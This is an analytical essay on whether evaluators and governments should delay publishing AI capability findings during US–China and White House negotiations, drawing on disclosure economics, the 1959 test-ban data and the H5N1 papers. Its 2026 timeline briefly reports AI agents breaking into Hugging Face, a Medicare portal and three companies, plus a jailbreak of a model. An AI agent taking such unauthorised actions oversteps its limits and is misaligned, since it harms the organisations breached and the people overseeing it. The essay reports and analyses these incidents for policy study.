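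A serious objection comes from Carnegie and Carson themselves, who expect governments to stay silent about facts that incriminate themselves or their allies, even when a perfectly secure organisation is ready to receive them. Such a government faces no dilemma because it gains nothing from disclosure, and outsiders can't see what it has withheld. A developer with an alarming finding about its own model is in much the same position, and perhaps its government is too. Confidentiality would therefore encourage disclosure of findings about rivals' models more than findings about one's own. CAISI's two assessments in July 2026, both of Chinese models, fit that pattern, though other explanations are possible.

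The defender can answer that developers may have other reasons to report on themselves, such as a legal duty or the regulatory leniency that the White House's task force has recommended for companies that report in good faith. Confidentiality might then determine whether they report fully or only minimally. This is plausible, but the argument covers only information shared in confidence. A company that publishes its own finding breaks no confidence. An evaluator or a government testing body might break the confidence of the company that gave it access, but not that of the other delegation in the negotiations.

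### What a finding tells a rival

The third argument is that the other side in the talks may also be a competitor, which would learn from a published finding that a capability is achievable and how far ahead the holder is. Knowing that the capability is achievable may save the competitor from wasting effort elsewhere.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the underlying problem in a model of two states. One could build a new weapon in secret. The other can monitor it, and can respond by building weapons of its own or going to war. In each round the first state can invest in the weapon at a cost of *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability *λ*. If the first state does invest, monitoring detects this with probability *τ*. An agreement not to build the weapon deters cheating if

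δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war. *G* is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who is caught, and *δ*, a number below 1, reflects the lower value of future gains. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, the expected gain minus the cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses this reward if the weapon works, because everybody then knows about it, or if the attempt fails but the other state detects it.

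Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.05. The temptation is then 0.40, and the inequality holds if τ is at least about 0.38. The other state therefore needs at least about a 38% chance of detecting an attempt in each round. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

Spies and satellites may provide enough monitoring. If they do not, the first state has to admit inspectors or hand over information, and the other state may then learn more than it needs to, such as where a base is weak. Above some level of openness, the other state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. The *security requirement* is that openness stay below that level. If the limit in the example is 60%, any level of monitoring between 38% and 60% supports an agreement. If the limit is 30%, no level does, because monitoring has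 to reach at least 38%. (Inspections also change what each state could expect from a conflict, so the exact condition is a little different when an agreement includes them.) If openness never revealed anything useful, the two states could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The conflict between the two requirements is worse for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, and for sites where a state keeps other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, because a warship is large and hard to mistake for anything else. AI models are presumably among the harder weapons to limit, since a model that can hack into a water plant may also be an ordinary programming assistant. Vaynman has presented the same trade-off as a problem for new technologies in a Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging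 Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

Publishing a capability finding, like admitting inspectors, gives a rival information, but it also gives that information to everyone else. The argument for waiting holds only if the rival doesn't already know about the capability and could use what it learns. If the model is on sale, though, the rival can run its own tests. And if the rival lacks the chips or staff to copy the capability, knowing about it may not help much.

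The US government seems to hold a version of this view. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that classifying the government's cyber benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks it can and cannot detect. She objects that many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure will not learn the results either. A columnist at the news site Semafor defends the government's secrecy about its testing framework, partly by arguing that offensive cyber capabilities and defences are things "you'd want to keep private anyway".

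Allies may also have to wait. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their September models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that both were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had not confirmed the request. The halt to CAISI's reports may come from the same security concern, but nobody in these cases has said that the secrecy should end when a negotiation ends.

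The best reply to the argument comes from Coe and Vaynman themselves, who point out that too little transparency also prevents agreements. Their example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies, which knew how well Iraq had hidden weapons before, concluded almost entirely from presumption that the programmes were continuing. A rival that suspects an undisclosed AI capability may likewise imagine something more alarming than the actual finding.

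A defender could say that the company's government should share the finding privately with the other delegation. That would suit the confidentiality argument but not the argument for keeping findings from the rival, because the delegation works for the rival. For any one finding, a defender has to choose between these arguments, unless the two governments send findings to a neutral body they both trust. Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could run the US–China incident channel, but these could be national bodies, each answering to its own government.

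### Findings that turn out to be wrong

Investigators often have to revise their first results. Suppose the evaluator learns in late March that its simulated water plant lacked a login check that real plants have and that the model cannot get past. If the finding is already public, one delegation may have based its demands on it. The other may have suspected that somebody timed the announcement to pressure it, and the correction will seem to confirm this. Carnegie and Carson note that governments tend to suspect manipulation when an interested party makes a claim they can't check. After such a correction, they might disbelieve the next finding even if it is correct.

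A mistake can also do great harm. The American judgement on Iraq was wrong and helped lead to the 2003 war. But the error came from too little access to Iraq rather than from publishing too soon, so the case supports checking findings more than it supports delaying their publication.

OpenAI gave this sort of reason for reporting the Medicare breach late, then apologised. The company that had relied most openly on this argument has therefore largely given it up, at least for notifying a victim. The argument is stronger for publication, because the public can't repair the portal and loses less than the victim does by waiting a few weeks for a reliable account.

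Withholding a correct finding can mislead negotiators, just as publishing a wrong one can. If the finding is right but unpublished, one or both delegations may bargain on 12 April under the false assumption that no model can attack a water plant unaided, and nobody will correct them. The holder therefore has to compare the chance that the finding is wrong with the chance that it is right and matters to the talks. In the example, the evaluator has confirmed the finding by 1 March, which makes the second more likely, though one team's confirmation can still be mistaken.

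Publishing a provisional result is often better than staying silent or claiming certainty. The American and British institutes did this with Kimi K3, in an assessment they called preliminary and later updated. Headlines often leave out words like "preliminary", as a defender of waiting might point out, but having a second team repeat the test would reduce the risk of an embarrassing correction far more than waiting until negotiations end.

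### Which of these harms end when the talks do

Waiting until 20 April makes sense only if publishing will do less harm by then. An unfinished investigation justifies a delay until the checking is done, which has no connection with the diplomatic calendar. If checking takes three weeks, the holder should publish in late March, before the meeting. If it takes eight, the finding will come out after the meeting, but it would have come out then even if no meeting had been planned.

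Confidential details don't become safe when talks end. A report that would expose a source would still do so a week later, and a trade secret is usually worth about as much by then. Carnegie and Carson's answer is redaction. An organisation can write a full report for the few people allowed to see the details and a redacted version for everyone else. They have doubts about edited claims from a government with a stake in the matter, but a neutral body that has read the full version can vouch for the redacted one.

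Redaction can also withhold much of what a rival could learn. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article from August 2026, accepts that the government should keep back evaluation details that could help someone mount an AI-powered attack. It recommends "specific, targeted restrictions" rather than hiding the whole process. Under the same approach, the company could say in March that a model can break into water plants but leave out the method and the margin by which it succeeded. Some rivals would learn something useful even from that sentence. But they would learn just as much from it on 20 April, so anyone who finds the risk unacceptable is arguing for suppressing the finding rather than delaying it.

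One exception is that a government might want the other side to sign before the other side discovers how far behind it is. This advantage disappears once the talks are over, so it is a reason to wait until then, but it is a poor basis for an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement lasts only while each state does at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. A delegation that accepted limits on 12 April because it had misjudged the other side's lead may find on 20 April that it would do better without them, and may then not comply.

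The risk of posturing is a better reason to wait until talks end, since a delegate who has already signed cannot harden her position in response to headlines. But some talks have no final day. The US–China dialogue proceeds in rounds, with one due in November 2026, and bargaining over the White House Accord continued after the companies had signed it. A legislature may also have to approve the deal, which makes the delegates' audience even more important after the meeting than before it. At most, the argument supports waiting through a single meeting with a fixed date, when the deal is nearly done and the delegations cannot keep their bargaining private.

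## The case for publishing on time whatever is being negotiated

Opponents of delay would not make an exception even for a single meeting with a fixed date. They think a finding should come out once its holder has checked it and the people responsible have had time to fix whatever it exposes. Suppose the maker of the control software needs 30 days from the company's phone call on 3 March to repair its product. The company would then publish on 2 April, ten days before the two governments meet, and would keep to that date even if they were meeting the next morning. Opponents of delay therefore accept some waiting, and they disagree with its defenders about the days from 2 to 20 April.

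### Who needs the finding before the talks end

Notification reaches only the people the holder thinks of. The company phones the software maker, but it doesn't call the water utility that may run an old version the maker no longer supports, or the rival maker that may have made the same mistake. A utility that read about the finding on 2 April could disconnect its controls from the internet that week. If the company waits until 20 April, the utility loses 18 days because of a meeting it has no part in. Late warnings have hurt people in other fields.

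Legislators may learn of a delayed finding too late to change the agreement. Suppose the delegations sign an agreement on 12 April that covers only incidents causing serious harm, and a legislature votes on it in June. Its members will know about the finding by then, but they may have to accept or reject the text as it stands. If they had known in early April, they could have pressed their government for a broader agreement. If the agreement needs no vote, the public's best chance to influence it is before the signing.

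American lawmakers have already complained that they lack facts. In August 2026, after the Trump administration had restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on such restrictions, according to MeriTalk. The senators wanted Congress to help design a public testing framework, and wrote that "many questions of implementation remain" about the existing one. They asked about policy, not a particular finding, but anyone drafting a law on testing would presumably want to know what the tests had found.

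It is less clear how much companies and policymakers do with published findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, looked for responses to 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved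 binding action.

These figures weaken the claim that publication makes developers fix things. They probably understate what companies do, because a company that quietly repairs its model without crediting the evaluator counts as not having responded. They also cover only published findings, and companies may respond even less to unpublished ones. A defender of delay could say that waiting a few weeks does little harm if developers usually do nothing anyway. But if developers often fail to act, the people at risk have more reason to protect themselves, which they can do only if they know about the finding.

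### The people who choose the date

Whoever decides on a delay usually has a stake in the talks. A developer with an alarming finding about its own model may be lobbying against the rule the finding would support. A government testing body answers to one of the governments negotiating. An outside evaluator may have no position in the talks, but it depends on the developer for access to the model.

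These interests can distort the evidence even if nobody lies. A developer will find it easy to believe that a result hurting its case needs another month of checking, and that a result about a competitor is ready now. If everyone who holds unpublished findings thinks this way, negotiators will see a selection that favours the holders.

Developers also control much of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves and funded some of the outside organisations that helped with the rest. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list conflicts of interest in self-assessment among the main problems in deciding who should design evaluations.

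The conflict remains when a developer uses an outside evaluator, because the developer often still has a say in what the evaluator publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records some arrangements in which the developer writes its own summary of the evaluator's key findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third-party auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information should verify what developers claim about safety. If a developer said it needed another month to check a finding, such an auditor could see whether it was still testing. But the auditor would have to be free to tell the public, and evaluators and developers were still arguing about that freedom in October 2026.

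A conflict of interest does not prove that any particular delay is wrong. Someone who favours delay could accept the whole argument and let a neutral body decide. But that body would first have to hear about every finding, including those a developer would rather keep to itself.

### What deferral does to silence

Deferral also changes what people can infer from a lack of published findings about a model. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman independently showed that, under certain conditions, someone with bad news can't hide it by staying silent.

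*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose five developers have tested their models for danger and got scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is harmless and 5 is very dangerous. Everyone knows the possible scores and knows that all five developers have a result.

1. If all five stay silent, the public expects each model to score 3, the average. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 do better by publishing.
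2. The public then knows that the silent developers have 3, 4 and 5, and expects a 4 from each. The developer with a 3 now publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 4.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes as well.
4. Only the developer with a 5 is still silent, and everybody knows why.

Milgrom says the buyer in this situation adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman's version, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, is also about sellers.

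The result depends on two assumptions, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025). The first is that the holder always has information and everyone knows this. The second is that disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left others to explore the case of a buyer who cannot.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers a theory of why managers keep quiet. In its model, a manager may have no news and cannot prove that he has none, so investors who hear nothing can't assume the worst. Some managers with bad news exploit this by saying nothing, which gets them what another set of Duke University notes calls the "benefit of doubt".

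AI findings are usually closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's, because outsiders seldom know whether anyone has finished evaluating a model. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and evaluators have finished testing 70% of models, with dangerous and harmless models equally likely to be among them. Out of 100 models, evaluators have found 14 to be dangerous and 56 harmless. They are still testing the other 30, of which 6 are dangerous.

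If holders publish every result, only those 30 models have no report, and each has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If holders instead defer the dangerous results until some talks end, the 14 models with dangerous results have no report either. That makes 44 models without a report, of which 20 are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous rises to 20/44, or about 45%. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management use the same kind of calculation for the price of a product whose seller says nothing.

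| What holders publish during the talks | Models with no report | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a model with no report is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finished result | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Harmless results only (dangerous ones deferred) | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Nothing (all results deferred) | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Dangerous results only | 86 | 6 | 7% |

Readers who don't know that dangerous results are deferred still put the chance that a model without a report is dangerous at 20%, so they worry too little about these models. Readers who do know put it at 45%, which is right on average, but they now suspect 24 harmless models. The developers of those models have done nothing wrong, and they can't clear themselves until their evaluations are finished.

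If every result were deferred, a missing report would not indicate whether a model was dangerous, but the public would lose both the 56 reassuring results and the 14 alarming ones. If people could instead rely on holders to publish every dangerous result promptly, only 7% of models with no report would be dangerous, so the lack of a report would be mildly reassuring.

The general formula for deferring only dangerous results is

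p / (1 − f(1 − p))

where *p* is the share of models that are dangerous and *f* is the share of evaluations that are finished. If f rises from 70% to 90%, the probability rises from 45% to 71%. When every evaluation is finished it reaches 100%, which is the result of Grossman and Milgrom. A holder can therefore hide a dangerous finding best when readers think it probably has no finding at all. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, likewise makes the success of concealment depend on how likely people think it is that the sender has news.

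When no safety finding about a Chinese model has been published, it is already hard to know why. China Economic Review's 2026 article *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31, and only nine had one by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested many of these models privately, and outsiders would find it very hard to notice that a finding about one of them had been delayed.

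#### Whether people read silence sceptically

The 45% figure is based on the assumption that readers who know about deferral draw the right conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people do. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie. They earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

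Milgrom's reasoning implies that a receiver who is shown nothing should guess 1. Senders in the experiment disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have taken advantage of this. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

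The receivers in the experiment had an easier task than people reading about AI, because they knew that every sender had a number. People outside the laboratory also get less feedback. They never see a suppressed finding, and when a deferred one appears, they may not learn how long the holder had it. Professional negotiators may do better than the receivers did, but water utilities and voters have little practice in interpreting silence from AI companies. A VoxEU column on the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

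People may not penalise lateness either. In *Not Only What But Also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012) extend Dye's model to a manager who may receive two pieces of news over two periods. Investors cannot see when he received them. If he discloses only one piece, investors value the company at least as highly when he does so in the second period as in the first. If he had already had the undisclosed piece in the first period, he would have stayed silent then only if it was very bad. Investors therefore think it more likely that he did not have it, and they value the company more highly if he lacks the news than if he is hiding it.

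A developer with several findings might similarly lose little by publishing one late if readers do not know when it made each finding. Including in every report the date the evaluator confirmed the result would remove that advantage.

### Leaks

The water-plant finding may leak before 20 April even if its holder tries to keep it quiet. Suppose 40 people at the company, the evaluator, the software maker and the government office know about it, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before then. The chance of at least one leak is about 33%. A leaker might also choose the eve of the meeting, when the finding would disrupt the talks most, and describe it less carefully than the evaluator would have.

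After a leak, the company has to explain why it kept quiet as well as what it found. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe a case in which investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. Investors can then conclude that the managers had been withholding that information. The company would be in the same position if it answered a leak on 11 April with a finished report saying that the attack works only on older software. The report might reassure people about water plants, but it would also show them that the company had withheld the information.

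A leak probably damages trust more than publication would have, though nobody seems to have measured this. When WIRED described NIST's unpublished red-teaming study in 2025, its sources said politics was the reason it hadn't been released. If NIST had published the study on time, readers would mainly have learned about weaknesses in some AI systems.

### Alarm, dangerous detail and convenient timing

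A published finding may frighten people more than it should. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of a test.

But deferral can cause alarm too, once people know about it. In the example with 100 models, deferral casts suspicion on 24 harmless ones, whereas publication directs concern towards the 14 that evaluators found dangerous. The company can also reduce unnecessary alarm by explaining how the evaluator ran the test and what a utility can do. Some people will still worry about a danger they can do nothing about, and opponents of delay have to accept that.

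Supporters of publishing on time can more easily answer the fear that a report will help criminals, because publishing on 2 April leaves time to repair the flaw and the company can redact the steps of the attack. Redaction is harder when an attacker could learn what to try from the conclusion alone. If the software's maker can't repair the flaw, the company might have to withhold the software's name for months or years.

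Opponents of delay have a harder time answering the objection that holders of a finding may time its publication to sway the talks. A developer that wants strict limits on its rivals could release a finding about a rival's model on the morning of the meeting. A government could do the same with a finding about a model from the other country. Opponents can't dismiss this, because their own argument that people with a stake in the talks should not choose when to withhold a finding also applies to choosing when to release one.

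This objection supports release dates fixed in advance, which statistical offices already use for sensitive economic figures. If the company had always published 30 days after notifying the affected parties, nobody could reasonably accuse it of choosing 2 April because of the meeting. It could still manipulate the date somewhat, for example by waiting until 12 March to phone the software maker in order to get headlines on 11 April. An evaluator that announces a release date before it starts testing is less able to do this, because it does not yet know what it will find.

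Announcing evaluation dates would also help people interpret a missing report. Suppose people know that evaluators finish 95% of evaluations by the announced date, and that holders defer only dangerous results. If one model in five is dangerous, a model whose report is missing on that date has about an 83% chance of being dangerous, so the holder would gain little by staying quiet.

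## Does publication damage negotiations?

Supporters of delay predict that a finding published during talks will make negotiators less willing to compromise, and that the talks will stall or end in a narrower agreement. They expect the most harm when a deal is close and the finding bears on its terms. Opponents predict that talks will continue despite the news, and that governments will reach some agreements only because a finding alarmed them. Two older disputes, over nuclear tests and bird flu, offer better evidence than AI does because their outcomes are known.

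### The seismic data of January 1959

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. In August they agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they thought could usually identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Their report became the technical basis for negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which opened on 31 October.

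That same month the United States was finishing a series of tests in Nevada, some of them underground. The recordings showed that an explosion of a given size shook distant instruments less than the experts had assumed. A five-kiloton test would therefore look like a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common. The first movement of the ground, the main clue for telling a bomb from an earthquake, was also harder to read. By American estimates, the network would work only as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five. The American delegation presented the data in Geneva on 5 January 1959, and the White House made the conclusions public.

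The Soviet delegation, under Semyon Tsarapkin, refused to discuss the data. It regarded the August report as settled and suspected that the Americans wanted a way out. The suspicion had some basis, because some American officials and scientists opposed a ban. A joint technical group took up the question only in November, and the Soviet and American experts could not agree on how to interpret the Nevada recordings. At the end of December, President Eisenhower publicly blamed the Soviet experts and said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

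This is probably the best historical example for defenders of waiting. A new finding undermined something both sides had already accepted and delayed the talks by most of a year. But the talks did not collapse, even when the Americans brought a more insulting idea to Geneva that November, that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The Soviet side stayed, although Hans Bethe, the physicist who had to present the idea, wrote the next year that he had been embarrassed to do so and that the Soviets might fairly have walked out.

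In February 1960 the United States used the unwelcome data as the basis for an offer to ban every nuclear test except underground ones too small to identify reliably. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in March, on condition that both sides also paused the smaller tests. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit, where the leaders might have taken the matter further, broke up. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

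In July 1962, by contrast, the Pentagon released early results from Vela, its seismic research programme, that made underground tests look easier to detect. The United States then reduced its demands for monitoring on Soviet soil, but the two sides still could not agree on inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

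A later publication date probably would not have helped. The Soviet delegation objected to the data and to how the Americans wanted to use it, and it would have objected just as much in private. The United States could have avoided the quarrel only by hiding the data from the Soviets until after signing. It would then have signed a ban it believed it could not police below 20 kilotons, and the Senate would have found out.

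People who think a full ban was worth a few undetected small tests may be right that the data led to decades of underground testing. If so, the harm came from how much certainty Washington demanded, and keeping the conclusions out of the newspapers would not have changed that.

### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

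On 20 December 2011 the US government announced the advice of its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. The board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, which is redaction. The journals held both papers while officials discussed what to do:

- In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full, but only after a delay for safety reviews and public explanation.
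- On 29 March the US government issued a policy for reviewing research that could be misused.
- On 30 March the advisory board, which had now read revised versions, supported publishing both papers. It was unanimous about Kawaoka's and split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's.
- *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the board's first advice was announced. *Science* published Fouchier's in late June, after about six months.

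The delay led to revised papers that were clearer about how dangerous the altered viruses were; ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many people had understood. The delay also gave the government time to put a policy in place before the papers came out. But it kept no details secret in the end, because redaction proved unworkable. Nobody had a system for deciding which scientists should see the missing parts, or for sending them out.

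The H5N1 case supports a short delay in releasing details more than it supports secrecy. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so the finding was publicly known in outline when officials wrote their policy. That publicity seems to have prompted them to write it. No one was negotiating with a rival, so the case can't show whether publishing the full papers would have made a delegation less willing to compromise.

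On 20 January 2012, 39 of the researchers also announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the work itself, to give governments and others time to discuss the risks. They lifted it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, and even then scientists with American funding had to wait for one more set of rules. The discussion had no closing date, and each unfinished rule was a reason to extend the pause. A delay in publication "until policy is settled" could be extended in the same way.

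### AI disclosures and AI policy in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to it. More disclosures followed over the summer and autumn, while the US government was negotiating with AI companies and with China. Most of the June and July dates below come from two monthly surveys, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

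| Date in 2026 | Public disclosure | Policy step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | | Executive order asks developers to submit models for voluntary review |
| Mid-June | | Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (lifted 30 June) |
| 1 July | | Press reports "advanced talks" between the White House and developers on voluntary standards |
| 14 July | | White House announces "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers |
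| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agent was responsible | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing and incident reports |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | Press reports that developers have the draft standards |
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models hacked three companies | |
| 3 August | | White House says the testing framework is final |
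| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their report on the Hugging Face attack | |
| 19–20 September | | US and Chinese officials discuss AI at trade talks |
| 23 September | Press covers the Medicare portal breach | |
| 25–26 September | | US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 29 September | | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account of the visa applications | White House demands immediate disclosure of incidents |

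In July, during the White House's talks with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted within ten days of each other that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies would be subject to the standards being discussed. The White House announced a final framework four days after the second admission. The talks were private, and the framework stayed secret. A defender of delay could say this privacy is why the talks went well, but they produced a framework even though the findings were public, as opponents of delay would expect.

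The worst dispute of the year between an AI developer and the government began with a private warning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify it. The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it could not block only foreign users. The Commerce Department removed the last of the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. Private disclosure did not prevent the dispute, but this doesn't show that it made the dispute worse, since officials might have reacted just as strongly to a published jailbreak.

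#### Did the disclosures prompt the agreements?

Several policy steps came within days of a disclosure, but the disclosures did not cause all of them. Gold Eagle carried out a requirement of the June order, and the White House announced it two days before Hugging Face said anything. Warner introduced his bill on the day that OpenAI accepted responsibility, but a bill that sets up a testing framework was almost certainly in preparation before then.

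Even if a policy step closely followed a disclosure, that would prove little, because disclosures were so frequent. Excluding Hugging Face's timeline, the table has six dates between 16 July and 9 October on which the public learned of a new incident or an important new account of one. Of the 86 days in that period, 60 were one of those dates or within the two weeks after one. A policy step on a random day in that period would therefore have had about a 70% chance of seeming to follow a disclosure.

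More capable models could also have caused both the incidents and the policies, without either causing the other. Nobody can say whether the agreements would have come sooner, later or not at all if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet in 2026.

A policy's content is better evidence of what prompted it than its date is. The White House's October demand explicitly responded to Anthropic's visa applications, so that incident clearly prompted it. But Anthropic had told the State Department about the incident the day before the demand and published its own account only afterward, so notification alone was enough to prompt the demand.

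The risks discussed for the US–China channel also match the published incidents. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 星島日報, September 2026, in Chinese) reports that Bessent named out-of-control agents as a main risk when he described the planned hotline. Paul Triolo, the consultant who wanted the channel to protect sensitive information, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. OpenAI's agents had done that to Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The public accounts of those incidents probably helped shape the channel, though the negotiators may have had private briefings too.

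The White House Accord is harder to interpret. Its internal controls and outside auditors would be a sensible response to the summer's incidents, but the companies and the government had been discussing safety standards since before those incidents became public.

### The US–China talks in November

The U.S. and Chinese governments described their September agreement in nearly the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

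President Trump was reluctant to share much because of the competition. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and did not mention any published finding.

Negotiators left the hard questions for November. 玉渊谭天, a Chinese social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the September talks had been short of time. It expected the next round to cover which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

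Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how it would work.

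The AI dialogue was a separate meeting between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set it for 27 November, after a first round led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. A Caixin column from 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described it as still due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or whether the two sides have agreed on what counts as an incident. The only reported result of the November diplomacy is therefore an unwritten understanding about military AI, and none of the summer's disclosures directly concerned that subject.

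The leaders' meeting went ahead despite larger shocks than a safety report. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as the threats to the improved US-China relationship.

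A supporter of delay might answer that these talks were hard to disrupt because they were only an exchange of views, with little at stake. A binding agreement a week from signature might be much easier to disrupt, and the two countries have not yet reached one on AI.

A published finding that a Chinese model had caught up with American ones could still affect even loose talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Such a finding might take away some of that freedom. The two governments agreed to talk in September even though CAISI had published results on Chinese models in May and July, but those results showed the Chinese models still behind.

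### What the studies of bargaining measured

The theory of closed-door bargaining predicts that openness makes negotiators take more extreme positions. Cross (2013), in *Striking a Pose*, tested this in the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. He compared the positions governments took with how much of the negotiating record the public could see, and found that they tended to take more extreme positions when the process was more open. This supports the theory, though an extreme opening position does not always prevent a deal.

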